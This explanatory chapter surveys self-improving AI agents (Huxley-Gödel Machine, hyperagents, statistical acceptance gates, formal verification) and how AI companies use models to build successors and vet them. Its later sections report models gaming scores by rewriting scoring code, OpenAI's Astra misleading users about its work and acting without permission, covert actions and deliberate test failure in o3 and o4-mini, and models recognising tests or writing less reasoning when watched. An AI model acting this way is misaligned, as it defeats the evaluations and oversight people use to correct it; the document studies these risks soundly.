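The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that a good programmer is also a good self-improver. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this assumption and found that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, while a mediocre one may have descendants that do very well.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both use an agent's own score to guide their search. On two benchmarks, the correlation between that score and the later success of the agent's descendants ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. An agent's own score therefore predicts its descendants' success only weakly.

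Their alternative takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up every test that an agent and its descendants have passed, and divides by the number they have taken:

clade score = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose that agent A passes 30 of 60 tests (50%) and its two children pass 20 each, while agent B passes only 24 of 60 (40%) but its two children pass 33 each. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 70 of 180 tests (39%), and B's has passed 90 of 180 (50%). The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The clade score's correlations with later success were 0.78 and 0.63, though it uses more evidence than an agent's own score because it includes results from existing descendants. For an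 agent without children, the two scores are the same.

The system still chooses the parent partly by chance. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results of the agent's clade make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agents are sometimes picked, which provides more evidence about the clade. As the budget runs out, the draws cluster more tightly around the clade scores.

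The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each working child agent a batch of tasks at once, even if it does badly on the first few. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well, and creates a new agent only when it has enough results for the existing ones. At the end it picks an agent by a cautious estimate of its success rate. An agent that passed 45 tests out of 60 would normally rank above one that passed three out of three, because three successes could easily be luck.

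Wang and colleagues report that their best agent solved 56.67% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the best agents from the two older methods. This lead is slight; out of 60 tasks, it would be 34 against 32 and 30. The new method had a clearer advantage in computing time, needing less than half as much. On a related benchmark, an agent that had evolved with the small model GPT-5 mini was run with the full GPT-5 and matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

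A system that knew the true long-term value of every clade could provably make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses exactly one unit of the budget, and that proofs use none of it. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, including the computation needed to find proofs. The running system only estimates each clade's value from past tests, so its rewrites are not guaranteed to be improvements.

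### Whether the improving procedure improved

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that o1 followed to find weaknesses, and no agent could change them. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a system called Dream-RSI improves its own rules for exploring but leaves the coding agent unchanged. It improves these rules using simulations that it builds from the history of its earlier discoveries.

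Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the tasks and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. This matters most outside programming, where the old assumption fails. Getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at rewriting code, so the modifying part has to improve separately.

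The researchers first let hyperagents evolve for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. On paper review, the score on held-out cases rose from 0 to 0.710, above the 0.630 of an existing reviewer designed by people. The researchers acknowledge that the starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0, but a version that people had adapted to the task reached 0.590. The hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant.

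To measure the improving procedure by itself, they moved to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the part that makes modifications, gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders, and recorded how much the score rose. Five repetitions of each set-up gave these medians:

| Modifying part | Task-solving part at the start | Gain in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 |
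| Original | Evolved on the earlier tasks | 0.100 |
| Evolved on the earlier tasks | Original | 0.620 |
| Evolved on the earlier tasks | Evolved on the earlier tasks | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved modifying part, although it had never worked on mathematics. This is good evidence that the improving procedure had itself improved, and it is more direct than any evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

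The hyperagents had learned to write code that compared scores across generations and to store notes on what had worked. According to one note, the 55th generation of paper reviewers was accurate but too harsh, and the 64th was better balanced. According to another, a later change had overcorrected, so that the reviewer accepted 94% of papers, and the hyperagents tried to fix this in the next round. These practices are useful for almost any kind of repeated trial, which helps explain why they carried over to mathematics, but a person could also have built them in from the start.

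It is much less clear whether such gains build on one another. The researchers next let the whole hyperagent keep modifying itself for 200 rounds on the grading task. Runs that started with the evolved code reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier learning gave the first group a head start, but the second nearly caught up. The evolved code had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with its modifying part frozen, so the further rounds with self-modification switched on added almost nothing. The task may have had little room left for improvement, since a grader designed by people scored 0.670. When the researchers started from that grader instead, the system raised its score to 0.700.

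Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models were frozen, and in the main experiments people had fixed the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents. In a preliminary experiment they also let the system work on how it chooses parents, and they consider this feasible. They say future hyperagents might also rewrite the scoring. An agent with that power could get a perfect score by changing what the score counts, without having to remove any markers.

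## Statistical certificates and machine-checked proofs, 2025–2026

The language-model agents that edit their own code keep the versions with high scores, but some of those versions score well only by luck. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit such mistakes over a system's whole life. Its Statistical Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's rule that a system must justify each change before making it, but accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof.

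### An error budget for the whole run

The system separates suggesting a change from confirming it. Suggestions can come from anywhere, including random adjustments or a language model, because the guarantee doesn't depend on their quality. Each candidate first goes through a screening that takes little compute. If it passes, the system runs the candidate and the current version under the same conditions, on data that the screening did not use, and records the difference in score for each pair of runs. A gate then calculates a lower bound on the candidate's true average gain, and accepts the candidate only if this bound is above zero.

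The designers choose an error budget δ in advance. This is the total probability they will tolerate of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. Change number t gets a share δₜ, and the gate has to keep its risk of a mistake on that change below the share. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(any mistaken acceptance) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … ≤ δ

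This holds even when the mistakes are connected, for example because each change builds on the last. A fixed risk per change would make the total risk keep growing, but here the shares shrink so that the total never exceeds δ.

The guarantee holds only if scores lie between known limits and the trials are independent samples of the work the designers care about. The candidate, the current version and the scoring method must all stay fixed during confirmation. A failed confirmation uses up its share just as a successful one does. The system must also be unable to edit the gate or the scoring code, or it could simply report a pass.

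A test planned for a fixed number of trials can't be stopped early just because the results look good. Wu and colleagues use a method based on betting for designers who want to check results as they arrive. Suppose someone starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fifth of the current stake on the candidate in every trial, so that a win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A gate with a share of 5% can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least 17 wins.

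### The price of a 5% budget

Suppose the total budget is 5% and change t gets the share

δₜ = 0.05 × 6/(π²t²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly 5%. In each trial, both versions attempt the same task and score 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the difference between their scores lies between −1 and 1. The gate accepts a change if the mean gain over n trials reaches 0.02, or two extra successes per hundred tasks.

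Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value. If the change brings no real gain, the chance of observing a gain of 0.02 or more is at most

exp(−2n × 0.02²/2²) = exp(−0.0002n)

where the 2 in the denominator is the width of the range from −1 to 1. Setting this equal to δₜ gives n = 5,000 × ln(1/δₜ).

| Change | Share of the budget | Trials needed |
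|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | about 17,500 |
| 10th | 0.030% | about 40,500 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | about 63,500 |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | about 86,500 |

The number of trials each change needs grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the share. The thousandth change needs about five times as many as the first. But the first hundred changes together need about 5.4 million trials, and a change whose true gain is exactly 0.02 still fails about half the time.

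The size of the gain matters much more than the number of changes. If the gate required an observed gain of 0.2 instead, every figure in the last column would be a hundred times smaller. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its strongest agents on only 200 tasks. With 200 paired trials, the first change would need an observed gain of about 19 percentage points to pass this gate.

### Gains that the gate can't certify

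The 2025 experiments mostly tested changes to training settings. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes, the gate accepted one of ten proposals. The accepted change raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 pairs of training runs. On a larger set of images, a proposal looked 2.9 points better in four short runs but was 4 points worse in twelve longer ones, and the gate rejected it.

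A revised version from 2026 no longer counts several of the original acceptances as certified. One of them raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier set of images, from about 85.5% to 87.9% over 25 pairs. Accuracy varied by less than a point between runs of the same version, so the gain was very probably real. But a bound that assumes only the range of scores must allow for rare, large drops in accuracy that 25 runs might miss. With differences anywhere between −100 and 100 points and a 10% risk of error, Hoeffding's inequality would require an observed gain of about 43 points. The accepted change on CIFAR-100 gained 5.5 points and would have needed about 39 by the same calculation.

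The revision also simulates the gate in a setting where the true value of every change is known. Each run offers 40 changes, a little under half of them good. After screening with four observations, a candidate gets at most 512 more to confirm it. Wu and colleagues compared 2,000 runs of a gate that allowed 5% risk for each test with 2,000 runs of one that allowed 5% for the whole run.

| Largest gain on offer | Risk allowed | Runs with a mistaken acceptance | Good changes accepted per run | Good changes missed per run |
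|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.4 | 12.4 |
| 0.25 | 5% in total | 0.15% | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.3 | 16.4 |
| 0.10 | 5% in total | 0.15% | 0.3 | 17.4 |

When the gains were small, the shared budget caused the gate to miss 98% of the good changes. It prevented little harm, because nearly all the changes that the looser rule accepted by mistake made no difference. Only about one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

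Confirmation mattered far more. In another experiment, the system adjusted a program for numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve. With screening alone, 76.5% of runs at one accuracy setting accepted at least one harmful change. With confirmation, no runs did, regardless of how the designers divided the budget. Fresh evidence for each change may therefore matter more than a lifetime guarantee when a system makes only a few dozen changes.

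Better statistics could recover only some of the missed changes. A change with a gain of 0.10 passes the screening 39% of the time. If it is the tenth candidate to reach confirmation, it then has a 4.6% chance of acceptance, and no test with the same risk limit and 512 observations could raise that above 14.6%. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, a gate with a fixed limit on observations per change will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, however long the system runs. To keep improving under the same risk limit, a system has to use more and more observations per test, as in the worked example.

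### Reusing the test set

The worked example assumes fresh trials for every change. Reusing one set of test questions would take much less work, but it can completely invalidate the guarantee.

Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a system submits 500 sets of random answers and receives only the score of each. Most scores are slightly above or below 50%. The system reverses every set that scored below half, so every set now agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than not, by chance. It then takes the majority answer to each question, which combines these small advantages. The resulting answers would get about 71% on this test, though the system is only guessing and would get 50% on new questions. If someone had fixed those answers before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's inequality would put the chance of such a result below 1 in 10³⁸.

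The inequality fails here because it assumes that the candidate does not depend on the test data, but earlier test scores shaped this candidate. An agent that tries many changes and builds on those that score well does much the same thing, though less efficiently.

Wu and colleagues show that a fixed pool of questions can still support a valid guarantee if, for every confirmation, the system first fixes the candidate and then draws a new random sample from the pool. But the guarantee then covers only performance on the pool, so in the example, the claim that the combined answers score 71% on the pool would be true but useless.

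### A limit on what the agent may become

Wu and colleagues collect new evidence for each change. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) find a different condition for reusing a test safely, which limits everything the agent could turn into.

Their measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For a set of programs that answer yes or no, it is the size of the largest group of inputs on which every possible pattern of answers comes from some program in the set. If the dimension is 50, there are 50 inputs whose answers some program in the set can always fit, even if the answers are random. A perfect fit on those inputs is therefore no evidence that the program has learned anything.

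In one of their examples, an agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial, such as x² − 0.5. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 different points, so the agent can keep improving its fit by raising the degree. Each step looks like progress, but with no limit on the degree, the agent can eventually fit any finite set of examples without learning a pattern that holds for other numbers.

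The main theorem concerns the union of all the sets of programs that the agent can reach through its own changes. A learner can find a nearly best program in that union, from a number of examples that doesn't depend on where the examples come from, if and only if

VC dimension of everything reachable ≤ K

for some finite K. The agents in the theorem make a change only after proving that it raises their utility immediately, so requiring proof does not remove the problem. The proof is about a score calculated from limited evidence, and that score can rise while performance on new cases falls.

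Limiting each version separately is not enough. A set that contains only one program has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can switch to any such set can still reach every program.

Wang and colleagues turn this into an acceptance rule with two gates. Let ε be a margin of error that holds for every program in a fixed family at once. The agent accepts a change only if

- the error on the validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a minimum gain
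- the new set of programs stays inside the fixed family, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Each measured error may be wrong by up to ε, so a measured fall of 2ε + τ means a true fall of at least τ. Because the margin covers the whole family, the agent can reuse the validation set any number of times if the designers fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at the set. The guessing system above would fail the first gate, because a family that contains every pattern of answers to 1,000 questions makes ε very large. The rule also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best program in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

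The drawback is the size of the margin, which is roughly √(K/n) for n validation examples and a cap of K on the VC dimension. For a self-editing agent, a limit on code length can serve as the cap. A limit of ten kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, allows about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs, so the VC dimension is at most about 80,000. A margin of one percentage point would then require hundreds of millions of examples. If the agent could also retrain a model with billions of parameters, the bound would be useless in practice.

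Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better on new data than such worst-case bounds suggest. They reply that good experience with one fixed model gives no general guarantee for an agent that keeps enlarging what it can become. This is reasonable, but it means the theorem shows when a guarantee is unavailable, not that the agent will fail. The rule also works only if the agent can't weaken the gates. They must either stay fixed, as Lenat's protected layer did, or change only in ways that preserve the same limit. The three researchers say they have not fully solved the regress this creates.

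### Certificates for language-model agents

A change that helps an agent with tasks it used to fail can make it worse at tasks it used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the gains outweigh the losses. ("Harness" is another name for the scaffold around a model.) For example, an agent might fail 30% of its tasks, and a change to the scaffold might fix enough of them to add 6 percentage points to its overall success rate. If success rates on the other 70% change by at most 5 points per task on average, in either direction, losses there can lower the overall rate by at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, so the agent gains at least 2.5 points overall.

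With an error budget for the whole run, these guaranteed gains add up from one change to the next. But the rule can't accept any change to an agent that already succeeds on 97% of its tasks, because the agent can gain at most 3 points, while the same allowance of 5 points could leave a loss of 4.85 undetected. Cai and colleagues get past this limit with a second rule that measures each candidate's own losses. Proving smaller gains can still take more and more testing.

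They also construct a case in which a first change improves the agent but leaves it unable to produce any further acceptable change. A certificate that an agent performs better therefore does not show that it has become better at improving itself. This fits the earlier finding that an agent's own score only weakly predicts its descendants' success.

In practice, the gates are slow. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system built at JPMorgan Chase that adapts the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate for changes to an agent's scaffold. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the system's other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run each. These runs left out the gate for scaffold changes because it would have taken too long.

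Sengupta also leaves open whether the whole loop is safe. The published guarantees assume that the tasks and the evaluator do not depend on the learner, but this agent helps to produce both. The guarantees may still hold for it, but nobody has proved that they do.

### Whether models can now write the proofs

When Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, people still had to guide most proofs about programs step by step. Language models can now write many such proofs.

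*A benchmark for vericoding* gives models a formal specification and asks for a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark covers Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in much of the proof automatically; Verus, a similar tool for Rust; and Lean, a proof assistant that usually needs more of the proof written out. Models get the verifier's error messages and can retry a fixed number of times. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses classical algorithms and data structures, and its success rates exclude programs that pass the verifier without doing the task.

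| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the first combines the successes of several models. Even within one benchmark, success depends heavily on the subject. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that models together solved 44.2% of one group of Lean tasks but only 7.6% of a group based on the numerical library NumPy. On *AlgoVeri*, models did reasonably well at sorting and basic data structures but struggled with graph algorithms. Newer models will probably do better than those in the table, and the creators of the vericoding benchmark expected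 large gains in Lean within two years.

Models succeed much less often when they also have to write the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites end-to-end success rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 on 687 contest problems. The paper's own system, which assigns planning, specification, code and proof to separate agents, reached 7.8%, though with a different allowance for repairs.

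They also show that a high verification rate can be misleading. When they reproduced an earlier method with Opus 4.7, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of its answers to a set of simple programming tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the proof did not cover what the program should return. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The researchers point out that a postcondition can be useful without such a reference.

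In their own system, every proof does refer to the specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Since the proofs were valid, the specification probably didn't capture the task, although faulty tests could also explain the failures.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Proofs have become easier to produce, which has encouraged a more ambitious proposal. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty isn't possible, the proof may establish a limit on the probability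 of harm.

Max Tegmark and Omohundro argued for machine-checked proofs in 2023 on the grounds that finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks. A very capable AI that nobody trusts could search for the proof, and a small, trusted program could check it. The AI could not pass this check by behaving well only while someone was watching, as it might pass a test. People also would not need to understand the AI's neural network if the proof concerned a simpler controller that blocks every action without a safety proof.

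Critics reply that the specification and the world model remain unproved. Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that a formal proof is about symbols, and supports a claim about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. This is a minor problem for a sorting routine, because engineers design processors to follow an exact definition. But proving that a new molecule is harmless would require an accurate model of the human body, which nobody has, as well as data about the people exposed to the molecule.

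Supporters can answer that a world model need not be exact: it can be deliberately pessimistic, or cover only a narrow job such as running part of a power grid, where engineers already rely on mathematical models. This is a good answer for narrow jobs, but for an AI that can talk to people and write arbitrary software, a pessimistic model would rule out nearly everything useful, because almost any message might do harm under some assumption. The Gödel machine has the same problem with its axioms about the environment, and better theorem provers don't solve it.

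Vempaty and colleagues' results support the critics' point about the specification. More than a tenth of the proved programs still failed, even though the tasks have short descriptions and clear right answers. "Do not harm people" is far harder to specify than the requirements of a contest problem.

### Which parts can have a proof

Proof is now realistic for the parts of a self-modifying system whose purpose can be stated exactly. By about 2009, programmers had already verified a C compiler and a small operating-system kernel, which took years of expert work.

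| Part | What a proof can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Faster version of a routine | It gives the same outputs as the old one | Whether it is faster in real use |
| Acceptance gate | It never exceeds the error budget or installs a change that failed | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| Access controls | No request outside the stated permissions gets through | Whether the permissions are right |
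| Archive of old versions | No change can delete or alter a stored version | Damage done before someone restores one |
| Large language model | Very little about its behaviour in general | Nearly everything that matters about its goals and judgement |

The first row avoids much of the trouble with specifications, because the old program serves as the specification. If Google's engineers had required a new sorting routine to match the old one exactly, the order of equal elements would have been part of the proof. But such a proof only permits changes that let the program do the same job faster or with less memory. An agent that finds a better way to plan its work or choose its next experiment changes its outputs on purpose, and must rely on statistical evidence to show that the new ones are better.

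The two methods can work together. Designers could prove once that a gate keeps to its error budget, then use it to test changes that have no proof. The system could propose a new gate, as long as a fixed proof checker confirmed that the new one kept to the same budget. It could also replace the checker with a faster one that provably accepts exactly the same proofs. By Löb's theorem, though, it could not use the checker's own axioms to prove that whatever the checker accepts is true, so people would still have to decide whether to trust those axioms.

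## AI companies building the next model with the current one, 2025–2026

AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, and they accept the new ones without a proof or a lifetime error budget. The current model helps build the next by writing code, running experiments and looking for faults, while people choose the research problems and judge the results. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor without people, and say that no such system exists yet. Recursive self-improvement has begun in the broader sense, where one improvement helps to find the next.

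### What nobody can read

A seed AI would have read its own code and rewritten it on purpose. Agents that edit their own scaffolds make changes that a person can inspect. To make a new language model, however, a company writes a training program, collects data and decides what to reward. The program then adjusts billions of parameters in small steps, each making the model's answers slightly more like the data or slightly better rewarded. Nobody chooses the individual adjustments or can work out from the finished parameters how the model will behave in general.

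People can review and test the training program, and could prove parts of it correct. But a proof that every step does the intended arithmetic would not show what goals or habits the training produces.

In the formula for one round of improvement, models now supply many of the proposed changes (P) and much of the feedback (F), while people still decide what to retain (R). This resembles the third of Yudkowsky's epochs, in which the AI does a significant share of the work but the programmers' creativity drives progress. It matches only loosely, because a language model can help write a better training program without understanding its own parameters.

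### From Engelbart's tools to trained networks

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community.

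Yudkowsky put more weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers but did not improve their brains, whereas a better language model can do more of the research on its successor. Anthropic's account nevertheless fits Hanson's picture of how progress happens. Favaro and Clark write that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. They still expect fast progress because models can now do much of this work.

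Yudkowsky's recent arguments depend less on speed and more on nobody understanding what training produces. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that companies grow their AIs instead of designing them. Training rewards behaviour, and AIs with many different goals could behave the same way in training but differently later. They add that no test on a weak AI reproduces the situation that matters most, in which an AI could overpower people, and that nobody would get a second attempt. They want an international agreement to stop development. MIRI, where Soares is president, had by then put policy ahead of research.

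People who expect gradual progress accept that trained networks are opaque but put more trust in tests. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Yudkowsky on tiling agents, predicted in 2018 that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, each model is only a little more capable than one that people have already studied, so mistakes appear while they are still small enough to correct. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is also fairly optimistic about correction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks AI's risks depend on how carefully companies build it, and that the right choices can make them very small.

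The two sides disagree about whether a stronger model will fail in the same ways as the weaker ones before it. If it does, gradual progress gives people time to learn. Gradual progress helps much less if a model starts to behave differently because it can now recognise a test or avoid correction.

### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March survey of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR,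 an organisation that tests AI models, has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In one of Anthropic's tests, each Claude model gets the same code for training a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't show that real training runs became 52 times as fast. The task also suits AI unusually well because a program can score every attempt.

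A more open-ended experiment asked agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak model's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

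Favaro and Clark regard research judgement as the main ability that models still lack. To measure it, Anthropic collected 129 cases in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's answer better in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64% for the best model from April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' answers better only about 20% of the time. Models are therefore improving in cases where researchers go wrong, but the test does not show that they choose better than researchers overall.

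Claude also helps Anthropic decide which code changes to accept. An automated reviewer based on Claude reads proposed changes before they go in. Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had written much of that code, and the reviewer might do worse on code written by the same model, because it could have the same blind spots.

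### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. An agent that runs all day and finds nothing counts as much as one that solves its problem. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

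High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. The agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it had far more computing power by then, so it cannot credit the agents with all of the increase.

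### Whether the loop speeds itself up

None of these figures measures how much a better model shortens the time to the next one. Suppose that a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays as slow as before. The work as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If models do 80% of the work 10 times as fast (f = 80%, s = 10), the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the process would be only 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people could not review code as fast as models wrote it. OpenAI expects computing power and the hardest tasks to automate to become more important limits. To keep accelerating, the loop must also speed up the remaining 20%, which includes much of the judgement that models still lack.

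There is some indirect evidence of acceleration. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. AI's help with research could explain this, but so could companies' growing spending. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress stops looking exponential after adjusting for investment, and cites a chart by Séb Krier. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to compare research with and without AI help on the same computing budget. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's article includes such a comparison.

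### How a company accepts a new model

When a new model is ready, the company tests it against rules it wrote in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their usual form: if a model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place, and the company delays the model if they can't be ready in time. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must have no easy way to get that help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that companies plan evaluations during training, before release and afterwards, and set conditions for halting. Companies usually publish the main results in a system card, which accompanies the model.

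Evaluators try to draw out everything a model can do, because a test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability but may miss one if it prompts the model in the wrong way. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its new model, Astra, to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical abilities in computer attacks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. Later, as the model gains access to more systems, safety has to depend more on the model's own good behaviour. In 2026, evaluations that companies had meant to keep isolated reached real systems. OpenAI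 now trains its leading models without live internet access and no longer relies on sandboxing alone.

Companies do sometimes reject a model under these procedures. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model misled users more often than GPT-6 Astra did about what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and build later versions from it. This is reasonable if the training removes the faults. But if a company retrains and retests a model until it passes, each further attempt makes the pass weaker evidence that the faults are gone, just as reusing test questions does.

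### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, trained the models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions such as lying about their work or failing a test on purpose. The researchers measured the effect in artificial situations that gave the models a reason to act covertly. In one, a model came across documents suggesting that a high score would stop the company from deploying it. Training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

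However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. The researchers found evidence that this belief reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that the models had partly learned to behave well when they suspected a test. The rates also do not show how often models act covertly in ordinary use, because the situations were artificial.

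If a model can recognise tests, evaluators could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 5%. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in real use.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that in around half of cases, Astra detected that it was being tested. When testers told it that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. By this account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The podcast summarises the testers' work without giving details of the tests, but the change in Astra's reasoning is a serious problem because evaluators rely on a model's reasoning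 to find out whether its good behaviour is genuine.

### Safety cases before training continues

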